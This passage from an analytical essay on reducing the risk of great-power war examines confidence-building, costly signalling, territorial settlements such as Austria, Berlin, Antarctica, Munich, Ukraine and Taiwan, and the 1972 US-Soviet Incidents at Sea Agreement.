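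Histories of Track II focus on the meetings that seem to have mattered, which makes the average meeting look more useful than it is. But a meeting of scientists costs very little compared with a weapons programme. A donor could reasonably fund many meetings in the hope that one will help, even if the donor cannot tell afterwards which one did.

### Building trust step by step

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way out of the arms race that did not require a treaty. He advised one side to begin with a series of small concessions, and called the scheme *graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction*, or GRIT.

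The country would first announce that it intended to reduce tension. It would describe each step publicly before taking it, carry it out on schedule and invite the rival to respond without demanding any particular response. The steps had to be easy for the rival to check. They would continue for a while even if the rival did nothing, and would become larger if it reciprocated. The country would keep enough nuclear and conventional forces to defend itself throughout, so that a rival that took advantage of one concession would gain little.

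President Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. The Soviet press published his speech in full, and the Soviet Union stopped jamming some Western radio broadcasts. The two countries agreed on a hotline that month and on a partial test ban that summer. This fits Osgood's scheme, but the Cuban Missile Crisis had just badly frightened both governments, and they had been discussing a test ban for years.

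In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd used game theory to study what makes a concession convincing. An aggressive state would also like its rival to relax, so it too has a reason to make small friendly gestures. To reassure its rival, a state must therefore send a *costly signal*, a concession that an aggressive state would be unwilling to make.

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that being trusted is worth 3 to a state that only wants security, and 5 to an expansionist state that plans to take advantage of the trust. By giving up all its forces suited to attack, the first state would lose 4 and the expansionist 10, and smaller cuts would reduce these losses proportionately. With a cut of 10 per cent, they would lose 0.4 and 1. Both would gladly make it, so the rival would learn nothing. With a cut of 60 per cent, they would lose 2.4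 and 6, so only the state that wants security would make it. Any cut between 50 and 75 per cent would let the rival tell the two apart. A larger cut would be too risky even for the state that only wants security.

Kydd applied this to Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985. That August Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration dismissed the move as propaganda, because the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests and could easily start again.

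His later concessions gave up much more. In 1987 the Soviet Union signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles that required it to destroy more of them than the United States, and in 1988 it began to leave Afghanistan. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced a cut of 500,000 soldiers, including the withdrawal of six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. The next year he allowed the communist governments there to fall. Kydd argues that Western leaders came to trust him because an expansionist Soviet Union would not have done these things. Even so, President George H. W. Bush spent the first months of 1989 reviewing whether the Soviet change was real.

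The case is good evidence that major concessions can end a rivalry, but it has problems as a model. The Soviet economy was in serious trouble, and a leader without that problem might never have wanted to give up so much. Gorbachev also gave up control of Eastern Europe, which was a large part of what the Cold War was about. A rival that still wants the disputed territory can't reassure anyone this way.

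A costly signal also shows only what the current government wants. It does not solve the commitment problem, because the next government may want something else. For example, Gorbachev lost power in 1991, and Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The concessions that lasted longest, such as the withdrawal from Central Europe, were those that were hard to reverse.

### The declarations of 1972 and 1973

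Declarations of restraint require much less of governments. On May 29, 1972, at the Moscow summit that also produced the SALT I arms agreements, Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Basic Principles of Relations. The two countries promised to do their utmost to avoid military confrontations and to prevent situations that could dangerously worsen their relations. They also agreed that trying to gain "unilateral advantage" at the other's expense was inconsistent with these aims.

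The two sides interpreted this differently. Soviet leaders cared most that the United States had accepted them as equals and endorsed "peaceful coexistence", which in Soviet usage ruled out war between the two blocs but not support for revolutionary movements elsewhere. American officials put more weight on the passage about unilateral advantage, which they took to mean that the Soviet Union should hold back in the developing world. Meanwhile, the United States was trying to reduce Soviet influence in the Middle East, which Moscow could equally call seeking an advantage.

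The Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed in June 1973, had a similar problem. Brezhnev had proposed that the two countries promise not to use nuclear weapons against each other. The Nixon administration feared this would leave Western Europe without nuclear protection, and with help from a British diplomat it turned the proposal into a general promise to avoid threats and force. The final text also required "urgent consultations" whenever there seemed to be a risk of nuclear conflict. Soviet leaders could present the agreement as a partnership between the two strongest powers, while Washington told its allies that nothing important had changed.

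Less than four months later, on October 6, 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Soviet leaders had learned of the plan a few days earlier and flown Soviet families out of both countries, but did not warn Washington. American critics called this a breach of the agreements. Soviet officials could reply that Brezhnev had told Nixon in June that war was likely without a settlement, and that they could hardly have revealed their allies' plans. Both superpowers then sent their allies large quantities of arms.

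Kissinger flew to Moscow and negotiated a ceasefire, but the fighting went on and Israeli forces surrounded an Egyptian army. On October 24 Brezhnev proposed sending Soviet and American troops together to enforce the ceasefire, and wrote that he might otherwise have to consider acting alone. The superpowers had consulted each other during the war, but at this most dangerous moment the United States sent a military signal before it answered his letter. It put its forces around the world, including its nuclear forces, on higher alert. The crisis passed within days.

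The war in Angola did more lasting damage. As Portugal prepared to leave its colony in 1975, three armed movements fought for control. The Soviet Union armed one of them, and Cuba eventually sent more than 30,000 soldiers to help it. The United States secretly funded the other two, and South Africa invaded in their support. After Congress cut off the American money, the Soviet-backed movement won. Kissinger accused the Soviet Union of breaking the rules of détente, the relaxation of tension in these years. Brezhnev answered in February 1976 that détente did not abolish the class struggle. The following month President Ford stopped using the word "détente".

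In *Managing U.S.-Soviet Rivalry* (1983), a study of these episodes, the political scientist Alexander George concluded that the Basic Principles were partly a "pseudo-agreement", because vague language had hidden a disagreement about how far the two countries could compete. This did harm because each government expected restraint that the other had never meant to promise, then took its absence as bad faith. George thought the superpowers would do better to work out specific understandings for each region, taking account of how much each of them cared about it. The 1971 agreement on Berlin, which dealt with a single city in detail, outlasted détente.

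George's criticism is convincing, but it concerns the superpowers' competition in other countries more than the danger of a direct war. They did not fight each other in 1973 or over Angola. The declarations may have made leaders slightly more careful, but there is little sign of this in what they did, and both countries' nuclear weapons already gave them reason to be careful.

### The Concert of Europe

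The Concert of Europe is the strongest historical case for a general arrangement. After defeating Napoleon, Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia agreed to meet regularly, and they admitted France to their meetings in 1818. No two of these five powers fought each other until 1854, when Britain and France joined the Ottoman Empire in the Crimean War against Russia. In the hundred years before the Concert, they had fought one another repeatedly.

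Russett and colleagues note that the regular congresses ended in 1822, and that the Concert of Europe which followed had no institutional structure. Instead, the powers habitually called a conference when a crisis arose, expected to approve major territorial changes together, and tried not to humiliate one another. In 1840, for example, Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia forced France's ally, the ruler of Egypt, to give up most of his conquests. France threatened war but backed down, and the next year the four powers included it in a new treaty on the Turkish Straits.

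The Concert of Europe shows that vague rules can work, at least for a few decades, though the conditions of the time may have helped. More than twenty years of war had exhausted the powers, and most of their governments feared revolution at home more than they feared each other. They had also just redrawn the map of Europe at the Congress of Vienna. Branislav Slantchev's *Territory and Commitment* (2005) argues that the new borders kept the peace because they left the main powers with little to gain from overturning them and good reasons to stop anyone who tried.

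If Slantchev is right, the Concert succeeded more because of a very large settlement than because of general goodwill. That would also explain why its habits later failed to prevent war, once powerful governments wanted to change the borders. France and Sardinia fought Austria in 1859, and Prussia fought Austria in 1866 and France in 1870. The United States and China have no comparable agreement on Taiwan's status that regular consultations could protect.

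### How much room there is now

*Little in Common* (Cohen, Treyger and colleagues, 2023) summarises *Vanishing Trade Space*, a project by RAND, an American research organisation. For each of 22 security issues, the researchers judged how far Chinese and Russian interests matched those of the United States, how much was at stake and how likely cooperation was. "Not applicable" mostly means that China has no real say in a European question.

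| Group of issues | Cooperation with China | Cooperation with Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Indo-Pacific (7) | 1 medium, 6 low | 1 medium, 6 low |
| Europe and the Middle East (7) | 2 medium, 1 low, 4 not applicable | 5 medium, 2 low |
| Global issues such as space, cyberspace and nuclear arms (8) | 1 high, 3 medium, 4 low | 5 medium, 3 low |

The only high rating was for working with China on "promoting global stability", which is one of the vaguest issues on the list. All three countries say they support stability, but they disagree about what threatens it, much as the 1972 signatories disagreed about restraint. On Taiwan, the researchers saw room to cooperate only on preventing an accidental conflict.

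The researchers considered distrust the hardest obstacle to overcome, and they found little sign that cooperation on one subject spreads to others. Joint work against piracy and terrorism may have reduced friction in those areas, but it had not improved relations more widely. Many general interventions rely on such spillover. The researchers recommended dividing the issues into narrower topics and saw no prospect of a grand bargain.

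These ratings are expert judgements, and they probably make the outlook seem a little worse than it is. The US Air Force sponsored the study, which drew its list of issues from American objectives, so some low ratings show only that China and Russia would not help the United States get what it wants. In other respects the study is too hopeful. For example, it rates the potential for cooperation with Russia on Ukraine's future as medium, based on a peace plan that Russia's 2022 invasion destroyed.

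The common objection that general interventions are too hard to design applies mainly to declarations. Wording loose enough for rivals to sign tends to be too loose to restrain them, and more precise wording turns the declaration into an agreement on a specific issue. Shared organisations and Track II meetings are fairly easy to set up, but their effect on war is very hard to measure. It is clear how to design costly reassurance, but difficult to find a leader willing to take the risk.

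If the 30 per cent reduction that Feng and colleagues found also applied to great powers, doubling trade between two of them would do far more good than the flashpoint work in the earlier example, which cut the total danger by 3 per cent. But doubling trade is very hard. Among the close neighbours that Martin and colleagues studied, the median pair's trade grew by 154 per cent relative to the size of their economies between 1970 and 2000, when most governments wanted more trade. The United States has been raising tariffs on Chinese goods since 2018, partly because it does not want to depend on a country it might have to fight.

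## Settling a disputed place

Rivals on bad terms are less likely to go to war if they have nothing in particular to fight over, and states fight mostly over land. *This Land Is No Longer Your Land* (Poast 2021) cites a review by Paul Hensel and Hein Goemans, which found that 85 per cent of deadly military conflicts between states since 1945 involved a territorial issue. Poast also thinks that the likely flashpoints for a war between major powers this century all concern territory, including Taiwan, Ukraine, islands near Japan and the border between China and India.

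### What happens when states agree on a border

The 85 per cent figure could simply reflect states quarrelling over territory more often than over anything else, even if those quarrels were no more likely to lead to war. Vasquez and Henehan (2001), in *Territorial Disputes and the Probability of War, 1816-1992*, compared militarised disputes over territory with those over a state's policies or who should govern it. Territorial disputes were the most likely to end in war, and policy disputes led to war less often than chance would predict. These results generally held after allowing for the period and whether the states were major powers.

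Territorial disputes do not make war inevitable. Vasquez found that war becomes more likely as states resort to power politics to settle them. Diplomacy may therefore reduce the risk, although governments that already expect a war may be more inclined to turn to power politics.

Agreeing on a border seems to help keep the peace between neighbours. *Signing Up for Peace*, which covers the years 1816 to 2001, found that neighbours were less likely to fight a war or have a militarised dispute once they had settled their border. Owsiak, Diehl and Goertz (2017) studied relationships between states from 1946 to 2001 and found that settling a border made rivals more likely to move to "negative peace", in which two states are not friends but no longer expect to fight. Settling the border also made that peace more secure.

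*Alliances That Never Balance* (Gibler, 1996) found a similar pattern among alliances. War often follows an alliance, but how often varies greatly by period. In the nineteenth century, 72 per cent of defence and neutrality pacts did not lead to a war involving a member within five years, compared with 13 per cent in the twentieth. Gibler showed that many of the peaceful alliances were *territorial settlement treaties*, in which the members resolved a dispute with each other. He argued that these treaties kept the peace by removing the most likely cause of a fight rather than by balancing power.

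A selection effect probably explains part of these results, because the borders that states settle are often the easy ones. Gibler and Owsiak studied settlements since 1919 and found that agreement was more likely if, for example, international law favoured one side's claim or the two states were allies, who would have been less likely to fight anyway. China and the Soviet Union fought over a river island in 1969 and agreed on most of their border in 1991. China and Russia settled the rest in 2004 and have not fought over it since, but the hostility had faded before they signed.

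Most of this evidence also concerns neighbours, but the United States and China share no border. It supports settling the China-India border more directly than it supports a deal on Taiwan.

General rules against taking territory have had mixed effects. Hensel and Frederick (2017), in *The Territorial Integrity Norm and Interstate Territorial Claims*, counted treaties that oblige their members to respect one another's territory. As treaties with a broad obligation spread, states made fewer new claims, and existing claims became less likely to end in conquest. Treaties that banned only violent seizure were associated with more new claims. Neither kind consistently made states less likely to use force over an existing claim or more likely to settle it peacefully. By several measures, claims became less likely to end. The norm may therefore have reduced conquest but left more old disputes unresolved.

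Detailed terms matter after a war. Ceasefires have lasted longer when they included demilitarised zones, explicit guarantees by outsiders, peacekeepers or joint commissions to handle disputes. This holds even after allowing for how destructive the war was, how decisively it ended and how strong the two sides were. But armies that have just fought each other know how much harm fighting does, so the same terms might do less for rivals who can only guess at it.

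### Five techniques

**Neutralising the place.** The Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and France occupied Austria after World War II and argued for years over the terms for leaving. In April 1955 Austrian leaders promised the Soviet government that their country would be permanently neutral, on the Swiss model. The next month the four powers signed a treaty that restored Austria's independence and forbade it to unite with Germany. Their troops left by the autumn, and the Austrian parliament then wrote neutrality into the constitution.

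Stalin's death in 1953 had made this possible. His successors wanted calmer relations with the West, and they feared that the western part of Austria would end up in NATO, the American-led alliance. Neutrality also helped them militarily, because Austria and Switzerland together separated NATO's forces in West Germany from those in Italy. Austrian neutrality outlasted the Cold War. But a promise of neutrality does little if one party needs the place for a war it is already fighting. Fourteen governments endorsed the neutrality of Laos in 1962, but North Vietnam kept thousands of troops there because its supply routes to South Vietnam ran through the country.

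**Rival powers can accept the situation in a disputed place without agreeing on its legal status.** West Berlin lay deep inside East Germany, and the Soviet Union tried to force the Western powers out in 1948 and again from 1958. In the Quadripartite Agreement of September 1971, the Soviet Union promised that civilian traffic between West Germany and West Berlin would pass without obstruction. The Western powers confirmed that West Berlin was not part of West Germany, although the two could develop their ties. The four governments could not agree on the city's legal status, or even on whether the text covered all of Berlin or only the western half, so they called it "the relevant area". They promised not to change the situation unilaterally, "irrespective of the differences in legal views".

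Moscow wanted West Germany to ratify a 1970 treaty accepting Europe's post-war borders, and West Germany would not do so without a satisfactory deal on Berlin. The Berlin agreement took effect in 1972 and worked until Germany reunited in 1990. But the worst danger had passed before it was signed. In 1961 East Germany had built the Berlin Wall, which took away its citizens' freedom to leave and stopped the mass flight that had made the city so urgent for Soviet leaders.

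The United States and the Soviet Union ended the Cuban Missile Crisis by exchanging assurances at the height of the danger. On October 28, 1962, Khrushchev agreed to remove Soviet missiles from Cuba under United Nations inspection, in return for Kennedy's offer not to invade the island. Kennedy's brother also told the Soviet ambassador privately that American missiles would leave Turkey within a few months, which they did. Both leaders feared they were about to lose control of events, and secrecy let Kennedy make a concession he would have found hard to defend in public.

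Fidel Castro, whom neither superpower had consulted, refused to allow inspectors into Cuba. The Soviet Union instead uncovered the missiles on the decks of departing ships so that American planes could count them. Because the inspections never took place, Kennedy did not give an unconditional promise. The two governments nevertheless reaffirmed the understanding in 1970. The United States did not invade Cuba during the rest of the Cold War, though it kept trying for some time to overthrow Castro by other means.

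One way to settle a disputed place is to demilitarise it. In the War of 1812, Britain and the United States raced to build warships on the Great Lakes. In the Rush-Bagot agreement of 1817, each side limited itself to one small warship on Lake Ontario, one on Lake Champlain and two on the upper lakes. None could weigh more than 100 tons or carry more than a single 18-pound cannon. The race had been expensive, and Britain knew that the Americans could build ships there more easily than it could. Each side could also see what the other was doing, because neither could build a fleet on the lakeshore in secret.

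The agreement is still in force, but it took decades to produce an undefended border. The agreement did not cover land forces, and both countries went on building forts. They nearly fought over Maine in 1839 and had to settle the Oregon border in 1846. In 1864, after Confederate raids from Canada, the United States gave notice that it would leave the agreement, but withdrew the notice a few months later. Even states that agree on a border rarely leave it unfortified, as *Peace and War in Territorial Disputes* points out, perhaps because fortifications make promises not to attack easier to believe.

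**Setting the claims aside.** By the 1950s seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. In 1952 an Argentine party fired a machine gun over the heads of a British one. In December 1959 twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty. The treaty neither recognises these claims nor requires anyone to give them up. Nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can strengthen its claim, so building another base gives it no legal advantage. The treaty also bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions, and lets each of the main parties inspect any station at any time.

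When twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty, their scientists had just worked together on the continent during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58. More importantly, Antarctica had no permanent inhabitants, and nobody knew of any resources they could extract there at a profit. The treaty has lasted more than sixty years and survived a war between two of its members, Britain and Argentina, over the nearby Falkland Islands.

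### Places that make their owner stronger

None of these agreements gave either side a large new military advantage. A settlement is much harder if the disputed place is a source of power. Fearon (1996) studied this problem with a mathematical model in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*.

In a simplified example, suppose B owns a plain worth 1 and a mountain range whose only value is in defending the plain. If A attacks now, it has a 0.3 chance of winning everything, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, so A expects 0.2 from war and B expects 0.6. A demands the mountains in exchange for peace. If B gives them up, A's chance of winning rises to 0.7, and A can then insist on at least 0.6 of the plain. B would keep no more than 0.4, which is less than the 0.6 it expects from war now, so it prefers to fight for the mountains.

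B could offer part of the plain instead, and any share between 0.2 and 0.4 would be better than war for both sides as long as that land had no military value. Alternatively, A could take the mountains but agree to keep its army out of them. If this held A's later chance of winning to 0.4, A could insist on only 0.3 of the plain, leaving B with as much as 0.7. This arrangement works only if B or an outside power can make sure the army stays out.

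The problem is the sudden jump in A's chance of winning. In Fearon's model, war does not occur if each bit of land shifts the balance only slightly. A takes a little land at a time, never enough to make B prefer fighting to enjoying what it has left, and B may lose almost everything without a war. Peace after a concession is therefore poor evidence that the concession satisfied A.

Finland and its neighbours faced this choice in 1939. Stalin asked Finland for land near Leningrad, several islands and a naval base, and offered a larger but less useful area in exchange. The Finns feared that he would ask for more once they had given up their best defences. They refused, and the Soviet Union attacked. Finland lost more land than Stalin had first requested but kept its independence. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had let Soviet troops in without a fight in the autumn of 1939, and the Soviet Union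 annexed all three the following summer.

At Munich in September 1938, Britain and France agreed with Germany and Italy that Czechoslovakia would hand the Sudetenland, a border region where most people spoke German, to Germany within days. Czechoslovakia had no seat at the talks. The region contained the country's main fortifications, so losing it made the rest of Czechoslovakia almost impossible to defend. Britain and France promised to guarantee the new borders, but did not fight when Germany occupied Prague in March 1939. The occupation also gave Germany hundreds of Czech tanks and more than 2,000 artillery pieces, and it used some of the tanks against France in 1940.

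Some historians defend the Munich agreement because Britain used the extra year to build fighters and radar stations. Even if they are right, the agreement delayed the war without settling anything. The concession's military effect was a bigger problem than its size. Giving up land with just as many people would have been much less dangerous if Czechoslovakia could still have defended its new border.

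The statistics fit this argument. *On Dangerous Ground* (2021) found that neighbours were significantly less likely to settle a border if the disputed land contained sources of power. Efforts to manage the conflict generally helped settle other borders, but not these. Legal methods were the exception and usually made a settlement more likely even on strategic land. This may be because a court's ruling makes it easier for a government to back down, but governments may also go to court only when they can bear to lose.

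### Ukraine's two failed agreements

When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads remained in Ukraine. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, and not to threaten it or use force against it. Ukraine joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons and had sent the last warheads to Russia by mid-1996.

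The Budapest Memorandum contained "assurances", a word American negotiators chose because it was weaker than "guarantees". The signatories promised to consult one another if questions arose about the commitments. They promised to seek help for Ukraine from the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, only if Ukraine faced aggression or threats involving nuclear weapons. When Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Ukraine asked for consultations, but the Russian foreign minister did not attend the meeting. Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

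The memorandum only partly fits Fearon's problem. Ukraine gave up weapons that could have made it stronger, and its neighbour later took advantage. But Moscow controlled the codes needed to launch the missiles, and Ukraine lacked the time and money to turn the warheads into a usable deterrent. Russia also waited twenty years, during which it rebuilt its army. The memorandum looks more like an ordinary commitment problem, in which a promise from a weak Russia did not bind a stronger one. It did prevent a new nuclear-armed state, which was what Washington wanted most.

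Crimea does have the qualities that cause trouble in Fearon's model. It is the base of Russia's Black Sea fleet, and *What's So Important About Territorial Disputes in International Relations?*, from Political Violence at a Glance, gives this strategic value as a reason Vladimir Putin was unlikely to negotiate its return.

The Minsk agreements of September 2014 and February 2015 dealt with eastern Ukraine, where Russia was arming separatists and sometimes sending its own troops. The second agreement required a ceasefire, the withdrawal of heavy weapons and the departure of foreign forces. Ukraine was to hold local elections and give the separatist areas special status in a new constitution. It would regain full control of its border with Russia only after the elections and a complete political settlement.

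Much of the dispute was about this sequence. Ukraine argued that it could not hold a fair vote while Russian-backed forces ran the area and Russia controlled the border. Russia insisted on the political steps first. Neither would let the other control the border first, because whoever did would decide how the rest of the agreement turned out. Kyiv also feared that a special status would give Moscow a lasting veto over Ukraine's foreign policy. Russia, though it had signed the agreement, claimed to be a mediator with no obligations under it.

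The agreements saved lives for a time. The fighting killed about 2,000 civilians in 2014 and about 25 in 2021. But both sides used the pause to get stronger, and in February 2022 Putin recognised the separatist areas as independent states and invaded three days later. Zones and monitors have helped other ceasefires last, but here they could not make up for a disagreement about whether Ukraine should be free to choose its own allies.

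### Taiwan: an agreement to leave the question open

Taiwan has had a separate government since 1949, when the losing side in China's civil war retreated there. The People's Republic of China has never ruled the island but claims it as part of China. The United States and the People's Republic addressed the dispute in three joint statements, or *communiqués*, but did not resolve it.

In the Shanghai Communiqué of February 1972, the United States and China set out their positions in separate paragraphs. The United States acknowledged that Chinese people on both sides of the Taiwan Strait considered Taiwan part of one China. It said it did not challenge this view, though it did not adopt it, and it stressed its interest in a peaceful settlement.

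In the second communiqué, which took effect in January 1979, the United States recognised the People's Republic as China's only legal government. It again only "acknowledged" the Chinese position on sovereignty over Taiwan, although the Chinese text used a word closer to "recognised". The United States broke off formal relations with Taiwan and, a year later, ended their defence treaty. After the communiqué, Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which requires the United States to make defensive weapons available to Taiwan and to maintain the ability to resist an attack on it. The Act leaves open whether the United States would fight.

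The third communiqué, of August 1982, covered those weapons. China called peaceful reunification its "fundamental policy", and the United States said it intended to reduce its arms sales gradually. President Reagan noted privately that any reduction would depend on China staying peaceful. He also gave Taiwan what became known as the Six Assurances, including promises not to set an end date for the sales and not to press Taiwan into negotiations. Ten years later the United States agreed to sell Taiwan 150 fighter jets.

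These texts resemble the Berlin agreement more than the Basic Principles of 1972, which hid a disagreement. The Shanghai Communiqué stated the disagreement over Taiwan openly, and both governments knew what would upset the arrangement, such as a declaration of independence or an invasion. The ambiguity, which has lasted for more than fifty years, also lets every government tell its public that it has conceded nothing.

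For much of that time, however, China could not have conquered Taiwan, so it gave up little by leaving the question open. Its military power has since grown enormously. An arrangement that depends on neither side being able to change the situation by force will weaken once one of them thinks it can.

A final settlement that transferred Taiwan to China would shift power suddenly, and Washington could not reverse the shift if China later wanted more. Taiwan lies in the middle of a chain of islands that limits the Chinese navy's access to the Pacific. Chinese submarines could quickly reach deep water from ports on Taiwan's east coast, and Chinese sensors and missiles on the island would make it harder for the United States to defend Japan and the Philippines. Taiwan also makes most of the world's most advanced computer chips.

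Beijing has a similar worry, that an independent Taiwan could host American forces permanently. A 2005 Chinese law authorises "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes or if the possibilities for peaceful reunification are exhausted, so Chinese leaders cannot easily promise to wait forever.

About 23 million people live in Taiwan and have elected their own president since 1996. In regular polls by National Chengchi University, most respondents prefer some version of the present situation, and fewer than 10 per cent want unification now or later. A bargain between Washington and Beijing could decide their future without their consent, as the Munich agreement did to Czechoslovakia. It might also fail. Castro refused the inspectors that the superpowers had agreed on, and Taiwan, with its own army and elections, has much more power to obstruct a deal. If its leaders expected the United States to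 trade the island away, they might declare independence or revive the nuclear weapons programme that American pressure ended in 1988.

The political scientist Charles Glaser proposed a bargain of this kind in 2015. The United States would end its commitment to defend Taiwan, and in return China would settle its other maritime disputes peacefully and accept a long-term American military presence in the region. This would remove the most likely cause of a war between them. But China could break its promises later, when its position was stronger, and the United States would find it hard to take back its concession.

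O'Hanlon makes a more modest proposal in *A vision and policy agenda for a safer world*, published in December 2025 by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. He wants China and Taiwan to explore a commonwealth, federation or confederation that would permanently preserve Taiwan's autonomy. For Ukraine, he suggests a security arrangement to defend it without NATO membership. He puts disputes like these first on his agenda because great powers that may fight over them have an incentive to use AI against each other, which stops them from cooperating on AI safety.

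A commonwealth is attractive because it might separate Taiwan's symbolic value from its military value. China would gain a formal tie that its leaders could present as reunification, while Taiwan would keep its government and, presumably, its army. In the earlier example, this would be like B giving up part of the plain but keeping the mountains. Chinese leaders made a somewhat similar offer in the early 1980s, when they said Taiwan could keep its armed forces.

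China's position has hardened. In policy papers in 1993 and 2000, it promised not to station troops or officials in Taiwan after unification, but it left this promise out of the 2022 version. Hong Kong gives another reason to doubt that China would respect Taiwan's autonomy. China promised in 1984 that the city would have a high degree of autonomy for fifty years after its return in 1997, but imposed a sweeping security law in 2020. If Taiwan accepted Chinese sovereignty and Beijing then broke its word, other countries would find it harder to help, because China could call it a domestic matter. "Permanent" autonomy needs someone to enforce it, and O'Hanlon does not say who that would be.

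American encouragement would also be in tension with Reagan's promise not to press Taiwan into talks. O'Hanlon concedes that local actors may resist outside mediation, that badly timed efforts can make matters worse, and that none of his ideas will succeed quickly. He thinks even the search for a solution could give the powers a sense of common purpose. But the search could also convince Beijing that pressure is working, or people in Taiwan that their main protector is leaving.

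Recent statements have put more strain on the old wording. In February 2025 the US State Department removed from its website a sentence saying it did not support Taiwan's independence, and Beijing protested. The next month Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, called China a "foreign hostile force". In November Xi Jinping told President Trump that Taiwan's return to China was an integral part of the post-war international order. The American National Security Strategy of December 2025 kept the traditional line of not supporting any unilateral change to the status quo. In February 2026 Xi urged caution over arms sales to Taiwan, and Trump said he was discussing them with Xi. Yet one of the Six Assurances was that Washington had not agreed to consult Beijing about such sales.

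For now, the most realistic agreement on Taiwan would probably restore the existing bargain instead of replacing it. The United States could repeat that it does not support independence, Taiwan could refrain from declaring it, and China could reaffirm that it has no deadline for unification and reduce its military pressure. Each step would be easy to reverse, so none would require much trust. But steps this easy to reverse would do nothing to stop the balance of power from shifting.

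## Rules for military encounters and crisis communication

Even if governments restore the old understanding on Taiwan, American and Chinese ships and aircraft will keep meeting near the island. Rules of conduct are meant to reduce the risk that one of those meetings goes wrong.

When a foreign jet flies straight at a warship, the pilot may be showing off, testing the ship's radar or attacking, and the captain has seconds to decide which. Agreements on military conduct ban the manoeuvres that look most like an attack, so captains face this decision less often. They usually also set up a way to report dangerous behaviour, which gives both governments time to find out what happened before they respond.

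Suppose, using invented numbers, that pilots fly 1,000 mock attacks and one real attack on foreign ships during a tense year. Holding fire is almost always right, but captains have to decide 1,001 times whether to shoot, and a single mistake could start a war. If a rule cuts the mock attacks to four, captains face only five such decisions, but one attack in five is now real, so they have much more reason to shoot. A rule that pilots nearly always follow therefore makes each remaining breach more alarming, and the two sides need a quick way to explain any breach that occurs.

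Encounter rules and crisis communication do not stop a government that has decided to fight. If accidents and misread signals account for a tenth of the risk of war between two powers, a rule that prevented half of them would cut the total risk by 5 per cent, and a perfect rule would cut it by at most 10 per cent. The true share is unknown, but 80,000 Hours thinks most wars have not begun by accident, which suggests that it is fairly small.

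### The American and Soviet navies

During the 1960s the Soviet navy began to operate far from its coasts, and the two superpowers' fleets followed each other closely. Soviet ships cut across the paths of American aircraft carriers launching planes, and each side's aircraft flew low over the other's ships. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with a Soviet destroyer in the Sea of Japan, and with another the next day. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after flying low past the American carrier *Essex*, killing its whole crew. In November 1970 a Soviet destroyer crossed in front of the British carrier *Ark Royal* in the Mediterranean and the ships collided, killing two Soviet sailors.

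The United States had proposed talks in March 1968. The Soviet Union accepted in the month of the *Ark Royal* collision, according to dates from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Smith writes in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that the talks took only two nine-day sessions because naval staffs treated them as a practical discussion and kept them away from political attention. US Navy Secretary John Warner and the Soviet admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on May 25, 1972.

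The agreement required ships to follow the international rules for avoiding collisions and to keep out of the way of naval formations and of carriers launching or landing aircraft. Ships watching the other navy had to stay far enough away to avoid any risk of collision. Crews could not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at passing ships, or shine searchlights at their bridges. Pilots could not fly mock attacks or perform stunts over ships. Each navy had to warn of actions that might endanger ships or aircraft, normally three to five days ahead. A protocol of May 1973 extended the ban on mock attacks to non-military ships.

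Soviet negotiators wanted a fixed minimum distance between ships and aircraft. The Americans refused, so the text leaves the distance to the commander's judgement. This made the rule easier to agree on but left more room to dispute whether someone had broken it.

The two navies handled these arguments themselves, so neither government had to win them in public. According to FAS, the navies passed information about incidents through the naval attachés in each capital and met every year to review how the agreement was working. Officers could bring photographs and film of a close call and discuss it as a question of seamanship.

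The figures usually quoted for the agreement's effect are more than 100 serious incidents a year in the late 1960s and about 40 potentially dangerous ones in the year to June 1983. John Lehman, then US Navy Secretary, also said in 1985 that incidents had become much rarer. The fall is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Both figures come from the American side, and "serious" and "potentially dangerous" may not mean the same thing. The figures also aren't adjusted for how often the ships met. The Soviet navy was larger and more active in 1983 than in the late 1960s, so the danger in each encounter may have fallen by more than the 60 per cent the raw figures imply. But the deaths of 1968 and 1970 might have made captains more careful even without an agreement.

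Breaches continued, especially when relations were bad. In the spring of 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the American ship *Harlan County* was watching Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. *We are not hearing about any fiftieth anniversary INCSEA celebrations* (2022), an article on the agreement's history, reports that the United States alleged six Soviet violations in eight days. US Navy officials protested to the Soviet attaché, and after two more incidents the head of the Navy considered postponing that year's review.

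The agreement also had gaps. It did little to keep submerged submarines away from ships, and in March 1984 a Soviet submarine collided with the American carrier *Kitty Hawk* in the Sea of Japan. In February 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships near Crimea, where the United States claimed a right to pass through Soviet territorial waters and the Soviet Union denied it. Better seamanship could not resolve this legal dispute. The two governments settled it in September 1989 with a joint statement on which kinds of passage were allowed.

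Other governments copied the idea, and twelve NATO members, including the United States, signed agreements of this kind with the Soviet Union, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*.

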